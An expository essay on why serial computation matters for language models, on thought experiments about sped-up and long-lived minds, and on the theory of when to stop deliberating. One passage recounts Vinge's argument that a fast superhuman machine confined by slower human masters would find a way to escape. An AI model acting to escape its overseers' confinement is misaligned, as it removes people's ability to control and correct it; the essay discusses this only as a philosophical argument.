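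The paper proves that in certain artificial decision problems, even approximately optimal choices require serial computation. Its claim about mathematical questions is weaker because it relies on a resemblance between a school word problem and a circuit, both of which are networks where some results feed into others. These claims concern the hardest cases, so the paper's caveats about shortcuts and approximate answers still apply. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in order.

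### The fixed depth of a single pass

Modern language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, using information from other positions, but the layers have to run in order. One pass through the stack produces one new token. A longer question gives each layer more to do but adds no layers, so the number of serial steps in a pass stays the same.

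Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assumed that the network stores each number with about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, which is enough to record a position in the text. Under this assumption, they proved that a constant-depth circuit can simulate the whole pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work. One builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, shows that its depth does not grow with the input, and joins the circuits together. Since the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is fixed too.

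A single pass can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer can exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass, however it is trained. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. This would be a tradeoff, because parallelism also makes it practical to train models on a massive scale.

The theorem concerns exact answers to arbitrarily large problems. A transformer with many layers may solve small systems of equations in one pass, and the proof does not show at what size it would start to fail.

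### What written steps add

A model can get around the fixed depth by writing intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass, which can use everything the model has written so far. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. The model processes the whole text in 96 serial steps during training, but it takes 3,145,728 serial steps to write a text of that length one token at a time.

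Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens. In their construction, the model looks up one gate's input values on each pass, computes the output, and writes it as a 0 or a 1. The next pass reads this value as part of its input, so the model can use all its layers for the next gate. It therefore needs no extra layers, however deep the circuit is.

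The length of the chain makes a large difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared how the number of written steps grows with the length $n$ of the input:

- With about $\log n$ steps, a transformer gains very little, and they could not identify any concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.
- With about $n$ steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in.
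- With a number of steps limited only by some fixed power of $n$, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li and colleagues' proof also shows why short chains add so little. Suppose each written token is a 0 or a 1. A parallel machine could replace a chain of 20 tokens by trying all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible chains at once and keeping the one in which every token is what the model would have written. That many branches is feasible for an input of a million tokens. A chain of 1,000 tokens would require about $10^{301}$ branches. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the same asymmetry in its subtitle, "A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones".

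Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch. One task was to work out the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing one of five. Models that wrote the order after each rearrangement did well even with few layers. Other models received the same intermediate orders as extra training answers but had to produce them all in a single pass, and they did much worse. The benefit therefore probably did not come only from the extra information in training.

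The models' task was easier than solving the problem unaided. The researchers designed the chains themselves and measured whether a model predicted each token correctly given a correct chain up to that point. The results show that the networks could learn to carry out the steps, but not that they could discover which steps to take.

Later steps must also be able to use the results of earlier ones. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots as long as a full solution before answering did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it more passes but no intermediate results to build on.

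Another task in their tests shows how hard it is to recognise a truly serial problem. The model starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a prime, and repeats. Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the remainders are 9, 4, 5 and 3, and then the same four repeat. A million is divisible by four, so the answer after a million squarings must be 3. A theorem by Fermat leads to a shortcut for every prime, so someone who knows it can skip most of the steps. Cryptographers believe no shortcut exists when the divisor is the product of two large primes that the solver does not know, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not quite meet the conditions for hardness. The transformers still had difficulty learning the task without written steps.

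A network can also add serial steps without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. According to results reviewed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped networks can perform every deterministic computation that chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as chain of thought uses steps. The gain in computing power therefore comes from the repetition and does not require words.

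With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a universal computer. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta reports a 2026 proof of this for softmax attention, the kind that practical models use. But real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the survey gives 256,000 tokens as an example. A model that cannot store notes elsewhere therefore can't make use of unlimited time, because it runs out of memory first.

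### From worst cases to typical tasks

A problem in P can still take too long to solve. For an input of 10,000 tokens, a method that writes $n^3$ tokens would write a trillion, which would take more than 300 years at 100 tokens per second. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is likely to be impractical. A model also has to learn the method. Theorems of this kind show only that suitable settings of the network exist, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe linking them to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

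Some experiments suggest that depth matters in practice. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites a test of neural networks that learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, which had half the depth but 16 times the width. The extra serial steps may not be the only reason, because depth can also affect how well a network trains.

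In *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, Keiblinger (2025), of the AI company Prime Intellect, tested networks on short computer programs whose instructions could skip ahead but never back, so that nobody can tell whether a given line will run until the earlier lines have run. Transformers became much less accurate as the chain of dependent instructions grew, while a one-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads one item at a time and updates its memory, handled considerably longer chains. Keiblinger conjectures that AI agents face a similar problem when they read a long stream of partial observations. Agents can save what they have worked out in written notes, but they first have to interpret the stream correctly. The tests are more direct evidence about serial programs than about agents, whose observations may rarely depend on each other so strictly.

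A typical planning problem can be far easier than the worst case. Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the problems that a single pass cannot solve perfectly at every size, if standard assumptions hold. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that reasons before answering, a planning task with towers of blocks. The model had to uncover certain blocks and stack them in a given order. In the main version, the shortest plan follows a simple rule. It takes two actions to move away each block lying on top of a wanted block, and two actions to put each wanted block after the first in place. If three wanted blocks lie under four, two and three others, the shortest plan has $2 \times 9 + 2 \times 2 = 22$ actions.

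Gemini found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 wanted blocks. LAMA, a general-purpose planning program, failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans once there were about 25. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the simple recipe no longer worked, Gemini still produced valid plans for about 58% of the problems, the same share as before, but they were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The long plans in the main version required many steps but little search, because the recipe determined each step.

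## Thought experiments about very fast and very long-lived minds

Nobody has run a human mind at a thousand times its normal speed or kept one thinking for a thousand years, so writers on the subject have had to imagine such minds. Their examples support opposite conclusions. The example of a sped-up dog suggests that no amount of time can replace quality of thinking, while that of a person carrying out a computer program by hand suggests that enough time always can.

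### Vinge's prisoner and Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their homes, with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that they would find a way to escape over a period of years in their own time. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the masters.

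Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of mind, which is superhuman only because it thinks fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He found it hard to say what more, so he drew a comparison with dogs, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He left this open, but he clearly expected the answer to be no, since he called the difference between weak and strong superhumanity profound.

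Five years later, Nick Bostrom gave that answer outright in a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (1998), writing that no speed-up would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one. In his essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh used the dog to argue against the idea that faster chips will by themselves produce superhuman AI. He wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on many things besides speed, including years of experience and training.

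*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, points out that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true of anyone who runs out of time on questions they could have answered, but not of a dog, which could not answer the questions even with unlimited time.

### What the dog example leaves uncontrolled

The dog example leaves unclear what "a thousand years of doggy living" contains, so it may vary more than speed. At a millionfold speed-up, a thousand years of the dog's time take a little under nine hours of clock time. If the world keeps its normal pace, the dog gets one afternoon's walk and perhaps one meal in that millennium, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If the world speeds up too, then by Hutter's argument only the pace has changed. The dog is no faster relative to its surroundings, and the question is really about a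 very old dog.

The dog also lacks language, writing and teachers. A human who grew up without these and then spent a thousand years alone might not produce much recognisable insight either. So the dog's failure could come from its brain, its lack of a culture, or both. To isolate the brain's effect, an experiment would give a dog and a child the same upbringing and compare the results.

Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), has better evidence of this kind. Chimpanzees and dolphins still lack many human abilities after intensive training by people. So do ants, although they live in large, well-ordered societies. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Bostrom concludes that people owe much of their achievement to specific features of the human brain, not just to speed or numbers.

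He also uses the abilities of small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers as evidence that people do not need a vast society to be clever. *Superintelligence 5* questions this, because even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many generations through language. A lack of inherited knowledge does less to explain the limits of the trained animals, which had teachers but could not learn most of what the teachers knew. The dog's ceiling is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it comes from observing animals at their normal speed.

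### Bostrom's three forms and two kinds of reach

By 2014 Bostrom had replaced the weak and strong forms with speed, quality and collective superintelligence. He described the collective form as a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

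An ordinary Earth whose inhabitants all thought a million times faster would perform the same number of thinking steps in a year as MegaEarth. On MegaEarth, however, no chain of ideas would have had more than a year to develop. On the fast Earth, people could by July have spent half a million subjective years building on a discovery made in January, to the extent that the work needed only thought.

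A machine that could prove theorems beyond any human, but took ten thousand years over each, would not count as a quality superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition also requires it to be at least as fast as a human. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) considers an AI whose hardware might limit it to human speed but which could still be superintelligent in quality.

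Bostrom then distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something else. The direct reaches of the different kinds of superintelligence are hard to rank, because they depend largely on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how good the quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence does best on long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective superintelligence does best on work that divides into parts or needs many perspectives. A quality superintelligence would be the most capable, in what he admits is a vague sense, because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the others' direct reach. He suspects that these problems have many interdependent parts and no intermediate results that anyone could check separately.

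The three have equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it can eventually create any of them. A dog would not have it, however fast it thought. Over long periods, this may be the more important difference between dogs and people, because a mind that can improve its own methods or build a better mind can exceed its original limits.

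### How much time a speed-up provides

In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length, Bostrom writes that a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain, could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day if it ran a million times faster than the original. The conversion is simple:

| Clock time | At 10,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
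|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 8-hour working day | 9.1 years | 913 years |
| 24 hours | 27 years | 2,740 years |
| 3 weeks | 575 years | 57,500 years |

The figure is about right for elapsed time. But an emulation that never slept or took a holiday would get far more done than a person does in 913 years, because someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to work eight million hours.

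A millennium of one person's work is also much less than the work humanity does in a millennium. The staff of a 4,000-person institute together work eight million hours a year. The emulation has a continuity that the institute lacks, because one mind can build each hour's thinking on all the hours before it.

Another of Bostrom's illustrations is arithmetically wrong. He writes that at ten thousand times normal speed, you could watch a friend's dropped teacup descend for several hours. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to the fast observer. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop from a height of nearly six metres.

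The size of the speed-up is less certain than these conversions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also gives a fast AI about 11 days of thought per second, on the grounds that microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. But the speed of a mind also depends on how many operations its components must perform in sequence. If a computer needed a million sequential operations to reproduce one event in a neuron, a millionfold advantage in component speed would disappear. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* consider how much of a neuron's internal state matters to thought an open question, and the answer would largely determine how many operations an emulation needs.

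### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the inference from dogs to people. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any other person, machine or alien could. He gave a two-part argument for this in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel.

Deutsch starts the half about hardware from the fact that brains are universal computers. They can run any program given enough time and memory, so "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch applies this to specialised brain parts too. If mathematical insight depended on a particular part of the brain, a device that computed the same signals could replace that part, and someone born without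 it could have the device installed.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He argues that to claim we lack something no such aid could supply is to claim that the world cannot be explained, which amounts to "an appeal to the supernatural".

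Deutsch can accept everything Vinge suggested about the dog. Speeding up a dog's mind only runs the same program faster, and he does not think that program creates explanations at all. He would be less willing to accept the same claim about a dog's brain. In the interview, he guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle install a fully human mind in it, and that its smaller memory would be enough.

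Patel asked Deutsch whether the line between animals and people is so sharp. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a counter and jump at the handle. To Patel, the cat seems to be forming a theory and testing it, and if cats have limited creativity, people's creativity might also be limited, only less so. Deutsch answered that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, of the kind that also lets a wolf find its way through a forest it has never seen. He said neither animal can tell a story, which he considers the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

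If creativity is all or nothing, the dog example is no evidence about human limits, but if it comes in degrees, people may just have more of it than dogs do. Deutsch is more cautious about this in his book than in his replies to Patel. In the book he calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and allows that there could conceivably be other levels of universality on the way to that one.

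### Following a program without understanding it

The hardware half of the argument is sound in principle. With unlimited paper, time and patience, a person can carry out any program, including one that describes a superintelligence. Bostrom made the same point in 1998, and concluded that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues instead that people cannot emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm a person uses. People could emulate those algorithms given unlimited time, but many would take longer than a lifetime.

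A comment on *Superintelligence 5* gives the brain's processing power as between $10^{15}$ and $10^{19}$ operations per second. A person doing one operation every second, without a break, would need about 32 million years to work through a single second of brain activity at the low estimate, and 317 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe, at the high estimate. Methods whose number of operations grows exponentially would take even longer.

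Mistakes are a smaller obstacle than they seem. One participant in the same discussion had emulated a simple computer by hand in a class and thought that even a massive team would struggle to do it reliably. Another replied that a person who gets 5% of the steps wrong could use an error-resistant procedure. For example, she could do each step eleven times and keep the majority answer. If the mistakes were independent, this would reduce the error rate to about six in a million, but it would take eleven times as much work.

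The ability to execute every program does not show that a person can understand everything those programs can. John Searle imagined a person who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. A person simulating a superintelligence on paper would be in the same position. After a billion years, she might write down the proof of a great theorem without knowing which of her symbols were the proof. If anything understands the theorem, it is the whole system of person, rules and paper.

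She also needs someone to give her the program. A commenter in the reading group imagined giving an extremely fast computer to a monkey, which might know it wanted unlimited bananas but would have no idea how to use the machine to get them. The commenter expected to do better than the monkey, but still to be limited by his own ability to choose what to compute.

Deutsch's argument needs its second half because he does not treat running programs and creating explanations as the same thing. But the dilemma in that half is too hasty. A person's inability to grasp an explanation does not make the subject supernatural, any more than a dog's inability to grasp chess does. A good explanation could also have so many interdependent parts that no human mind could hold enough of it at once. Deutsch would say that this is only a shortage of memory, and that people can add memory. Notes on paper do not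 fully solve the problem, because a thinker has to bring the ideas together in her head to see how they fit. If she enlarges her working memory enough to do this, she has changed the quality of her thinking as well as the time available for it.

Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually reach any explanation, perhaps after extending their own minds, we still wouldn't know how long they would take. His claim is therefore compatible with Bostrom's practical claim, which is about time. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence might have so much processing power, and might find better methods so quickly with its help, that calling it qualitatively superior would be the least misleading description.

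### Gradual and sudden gains

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that even if a person could in principle simulate any superintelligence, higher-quality thinking is not just much faster thinking, because the two affect task times differently. Steadily increasing speed steadily shortens every task, whereas steadily increasing quality can leave a task's time almost unchanged for a long while and then cut it abruptly.

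The commenter's example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick method takes one second and guarantees at least 84% of the best possible result. Someone who needs a guaranteed 85% has to check every division instead. With 60 points there are $2^{59}$ divisions, which would take about 18 years to check at a billion per second. If a small improvement raises the quick method's guarantee to 86%, the task takes one second instead of 18 years. Making the computer 10% faster would save less than two years.

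Another participant objected that the boundary between speed and quality is blurred in practice. A better search algorithm looks like an increase in speed, and searching through designs ten times faster can look like better judgement. Running an experiment more often reduces errors, so speed can produce what seems to be quality. A small increase in speed can also change the outcome suddenly when there is a deadline. For example, a student who needs 61 minutes for a one-hour exam question would finish in time by working 2% faster.

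Comparing several tasks is a cleaner way to tell a gain in speed from a gain in quality. If a mind runs the same program ten times faster and never has to wait for anything, every task takes a tenth of the time, so a task that took a hundred times as long as another still does. An improvement in quality changes the ratios between task times, because a new idea helps with some problems and not with others. The test fails for a mind that uses its extra speed to discover new ideas, but then its quality has changed too.

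### What a mind would need for a thousand years

If somebody ran a human mind at a million times normal speed for nine hours, it would have about a thousand years to think, but it would need more than time to make use of those years.

A very long-lived mind needs memory. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. If a seventy-year life produces that much, a thousand years would produce about fourteen billion bits, which is less than two gigabytes. A computer could easily store that, though an unmodified brain might not have the room. Finding the right memory after eight centuries, and noticing that it matters to today's problem, would be much harder. More time to think makes this harder still, because it adds more memories to search.

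A fast mind also needs a reason to continue. Deutsch told Patel that an acquaintance, Brett Hall, could learn Mandarin and would like to speak it, but will never want it enough to make the effort. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who were forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. An isolated emulation would have no such outside pressure. When the reading group asked what people would do if they were ten times faster, one participant expected many to master several professions and others to play ten times as many video games.

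Vinge thought that a fast, weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In the same essay, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. At a millionfold speed-up, a mind would experience tens of thousands of years in a few weeks of outside time, but it would reach three thousand years in 26 hours. The two figures may differ because burning out and becoming repetitive are different failures, but Vinge gave no evidence for either figure, and nobody else has any.

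The need for correction may be the hardest to meet. If a theory is built from 1,000 conclusions, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.004%. A critic who catches nine out of ten errors raises that chance to 37%, and one who catches 99 out of 100 raises it to 90%. A lone thinker can check her own work, but she will tend to miss the same mistakes again. She could hardly rely on an ordinary human colleague, because even a reply sent within a day would reach her 2,700 subjective years later.

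Bostrom expected fast minds to interact mainly with each other for this reason, and to live close together. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a light signal to the other side of the Earth would seem to take as long as a flight there does for us. A group of fast critics would solve much of the problem, provided they did not all share the same blind spots, as copies of one person might. But the example would then be about a fast society, and that society would still lack most kinds of new evidence. Someone in the reading group gave the example of a farmer who is ten times quicker but still gets only one summer a year.

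### How far to trust such intuitions

A thought experiment can refute a general claim without any measurements. Anyone who agrees that a dog's mind would never work out chess, however long it ran, has to give up the idea that enough speed makes any mind as capable as any other. But we can't learn from this thought experiment whether there is a limit to what a human mind could work out, or where that limit lies.

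Intuitions are much less reliable about how much extra thinking time would achieve. Bostrom notes that nobody has experience of human-level minds that differ greatly in speed. Nobody can picture a thousand years either, so people who think about Vinge's prisoner tend to imagine themselves, alert and determined, for a few years at most. They assume without noticing that the prisoner has the necessary memory and motivation.

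The same mailing-list exchange contains an example of how such judgements go wrong. Bostrom's correspondent asked whether a philosopher in ancient Rome who set a test of superintelligence would decide that modern people passed it. Bostrom replied that a gifted Roman child, brought up today, could do everything we can. The philosopher might be sure that modern people had better minds, when most of what impressed him was knowledge that people with minds like his had built up over two thousand years.

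## The theory of when to stop thinking

A mind with a thousand years available should decide how long to think about a problem by weighing how much further thought is likely to improve its decision against the harm the delay would do. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished in 1952 between reasoning that ignores the time and effort thinking takes and reasoning that accounts for them, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. In the 1980s AI researchers developed this distinction into a working theory because they wanted programs that could act sensibly under time pressure.

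### Programs that can stop at any moment

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, imagined a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot can see each object only after it passes the partition and must classify it before it reaches the end. A conventional program that needs eight seconds has produced no answer after seven. Dean and Boddy proposed using interruptible programs instead, which they called anytime algorithms. The robot can pause and resume such a program with almost no overhead, and the answers improve predictably with time.

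If several objects are on the belt, the robot also has to divide its thinking time between them. When returns diminish, it should give each moment to the object where that moment adds the most value. Deadlines complicate this. If object A reaches the end in 10 seconds and object B in 20, the last 10 seconds can only go to B, so the robot should plan backwards, assigning those seconds to B before it divides the first 10 between the two.

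The harm from delay can also change which method of thinking is best. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a program that estimates whether an intensive-care patient has a certain condition. One method improves slowly but becomes very precise. Another leaves out less important parts of the medical model, so it improves quickly at first but more slowly later. The slow method is better while the patient can wait, but the quick one is better if her oxygen level suddenly drops, because an early answer is then more valuable.

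### The value of computation

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of thinking as an action with a cost and an uncertain benefit. Looking one step ahead, the value of a computation is

$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - c,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the current estimate of how good option $i$ is, $\mu_i'$ is the estimate after the computation, and $c$ is the computation's cost. A mind should go on thinking as long as some computation has a positive value.

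Suppose the best option so far is worth 10. Ten more minutes of thought would use time worth 0.5 and give a 20% chance of finding an option worth 16. The expected improvement is $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$, so the net gain is 0.7 and it makes sense to keep thinking. If no better option turns up and the chance for the next ten minutes is only 5%, the expected improvement falls to 0.3 and the net gain to −0.2, so it makes sense to stop and take the option worth 10.

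This rule can stop too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains that it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. In the example, the ten minutes with a 5% chance might make possible another ten with a 40% chance. Planning for both brings an expected improvement of about 2.6 at an expected cost of about 1, even though the first ten minutes alone look like a loss. Hay and colleagues proved that the rule never continues too long, because whenever it recommends more thought, the best possible policy does too. Stopping is safe if the rule would also recommend stopping in every situation that further thought could lead to, as it would if the chance of success kept falling.

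They also proved a limit on the average thinking time under the best policy. The expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of learning everything relevant at once, divided by the cost of one computation. If no option in the example is worth more than 16, perfect knowledge can add at most 6. That equals the cost of twelve ten-minute periods of thinking, so the best policy uses at most two hours on average.

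A single decision can take much longer than the average. Hay and colleagues give the example of a program choosing between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program tests the uncertain action in simulations. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the two possible success rates are again equally likely. The program cannot recover the time it has already spent, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Results are less likely to stay balanced as the run gets longer, but when they do, even the best policy can spend more time on a decision than the decision is worth.

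Thinking also has no value when it cannot change the decision. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Their program calculates the probability of respiratory failure to help decide whether she needs a ventilator. Using one needlessly could lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia, while a delay could lead to cardiac arrest.

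Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless ventilator does 20 points of harm and untreated respiratory failure does 80. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the probability of respiratory failure is above 20%. The current estimate is 30%, so without further thought the doctors should treat her. If a full calculation would return either 25% or 35%, it is worth nothing, because they would treat her in both cases. If it would return 10% or 50% with equal chances, then half the time it would lead them to withhold treatment, avoiding 10 points of harm on average. The calculation is therefore worth 5 points, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

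### How long a faster mind should think

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out the best stopping time for a program with diminishing returns. After $t$ seconds, the net value of its thinking is

$$u(t) = 1 - e^{-kt} - ct,$$

where $k$ is the rate at which the answer improves and $c$ is the cost of each second of delay. The program should stop when another moment of thought gains exactly as much as it costs, which happens at $t^* = \ln(k/c)/k$. With $k = 0.1$ and $c = 0.04$, it should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the cost of delay doubles, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. (Both values include a small charge for the hundredth of a second that the program spends choosing its stopping time.)

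Making the mind faster multiplies $k$. With the cost of delay at 0.04 per second, the formula gives:

| Speed | Best stopping time | Same thinking at the original speed | Quality of the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds | 60% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 8.0 seconds | 16 seconds | 80% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 3.2 seconds | 32 seconds | 96% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.55 seconds | 55 seconds | 99.6% | 0.97 |

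Here, a faster mind answers sooner and also thinks more before it answers. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. When the penalty for delay is very high, though, a faster mind may take more clock time. At a penalty of 0.08 per second, the original mind should think for 2.2 seconds and one twice as fast should think for 4.6 seconds, because it gets enough done in each second to justify the longer wait.

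### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

Psychologists often describe a choice between two answers with the drift-diffusion model. The mind keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Random noise of size $s$ pushes the total up and down, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer by $v$ per unit of time. The mind gives the correct answer if the total reaches an upper boundary $a$ first, and the wrong answer if it reaches $-a$ first. The accuracy and the mean decision time are

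$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \bar{T} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right).$$

The formula for the time follows from the one for accuracy. The total ends at $a$ with probability $P$ and at $-a$ otherwise, so its average final value is $a(2P - 1)$, which equals $a\tanh(va/s^2)$. Since the total moves by $v$ per unit of time on average, dividing this value by $v$ gives the mean time.

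A higher boundary means a more cautious mind. With $v = s = 1$, the results are:

| Boundary | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Raising the boundary from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and takes about half a unit more time. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 10 points and takes more than twice as much extra time.

The model also separates speed from quality. A mind that runs the same process twice as fast accumulates twice the drift and twice the variance $s^2$ per unit of time. At a boundary of 1, it is still right 88% of the time but needs only 0.38 units of time. A mind that extracts better evidence, with twice the drift and the same noise, is right 98% of the time and needs 0.48 units. The faster mind can also reach 98% by raising its boundary to 2, but it then needs 0.96 units.

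### Why slow decisions can be less accurate

If an experimenter interrupts the process at a fixed time and asks for the more likely answer, more time always increases accuracy. With $v = s = 1$, accuracy is 84% after one unit of time and 98% after four. But when the mind decides when to stop, and the boundary stays constant, its quick and slow answers to equally hard questions are equally accurate, because it stops with the same amount of evidence in both cases.

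*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that a constant boundary is the best policy for a person who knows how far apart two options are but not which is better. If her evidence is still balanced after a long time, she can put this down to noise and carry on as if she had just started. But if she does not know how far apart the options are, balanced evidence after a long time suggests that they are almost equally good, so there is little to gain from finding out which is better. She should therefore accept weaker and weaker evidence as time passes.

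With the settings Fudenberg and colleagues used in a simulation, the best boundary is roughly $10/(1+t)$. It falls from 10 at the start to 5 after one unit of time, 2 after four and 1 after nine. If two options differ in value by 0.5, the person picks the better one 92% of the time when she decides at time 1, 73% at time 4 and 62% at time 9.

Fudenberg and colleagues proved that in this model slower decisions are less accurate on average, provided the person's expectations about the options are correct. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who start out more uncertain about one of the options and can choose which option to study. The pattern also fits an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which people took longer on average when they chose the generally less popular of two items. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter later found that faster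 moves tend to be better in professional chess.

### The selection problem in data on thinking time

It would be a mistake to conclude from such data that thinking does harm. Even with a constant boundary, a mixture of easy and hard questions produces the same pattern. Suppose the drift is 2 for easy questions and 0.5 for hard ones, with noise of 1:

| Questions | Boundary 1 | Boundary 2 |
|---|---|---|
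| Easy | 98% correct, mean time 0.48 | over 99.9% correct, mean time 1.00 |
| Hard | 73% correct, mean time 0.92 | 88% correct, mean time 3.05 |

At either boundary, the questions that take longer get worse answers, because hard questions cause both long thought and errors. Yet moving to the higher boundary, and so thinking for longer, improves the answers to both easy and hard questions.

The bias can also go the other way. If careful people think longer and also know more, comparing people could make thinking look more useful than it is. Fudenberg and colleagues note that someone who minds delay much less than another person will choose more slowly and more accurately. People also tend to spend longer choosing an apartment than choosing lunch, even if the options differ by the same amount in value, because they are less sure beforehand what an apartment will be worth to them.

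To measure the effect of thinking time, a researcher has to set the time limit, preferably at random, and give the same questions under each limit. Adjusting for question difficulty helps only partly, because people respond to difficulties the researcher has not measured. The same problem arises with language models that write their longest reasoning on questions they get wrong.

### Good use of time as part of intelligence

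Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from those limits. Roughly, they call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same surroundings.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this idea to people. They define the best mind for a given brain as the one that achieves the most over a lifetime, in a world that keeps changing while the mind deliberates. For a single decision, the best method has the highest expected value after subtracting what the person could otherwise have gained with the time and attention it takes. For example, someone who wants to win at least \$5 may accept the second of seven gambles because all its payoffs lie between \$5.50 and \$9.75, without looking at the other five. This can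 be the best policy once the effort of looking is counted, even if it may be a mistake judged only by the final choice.

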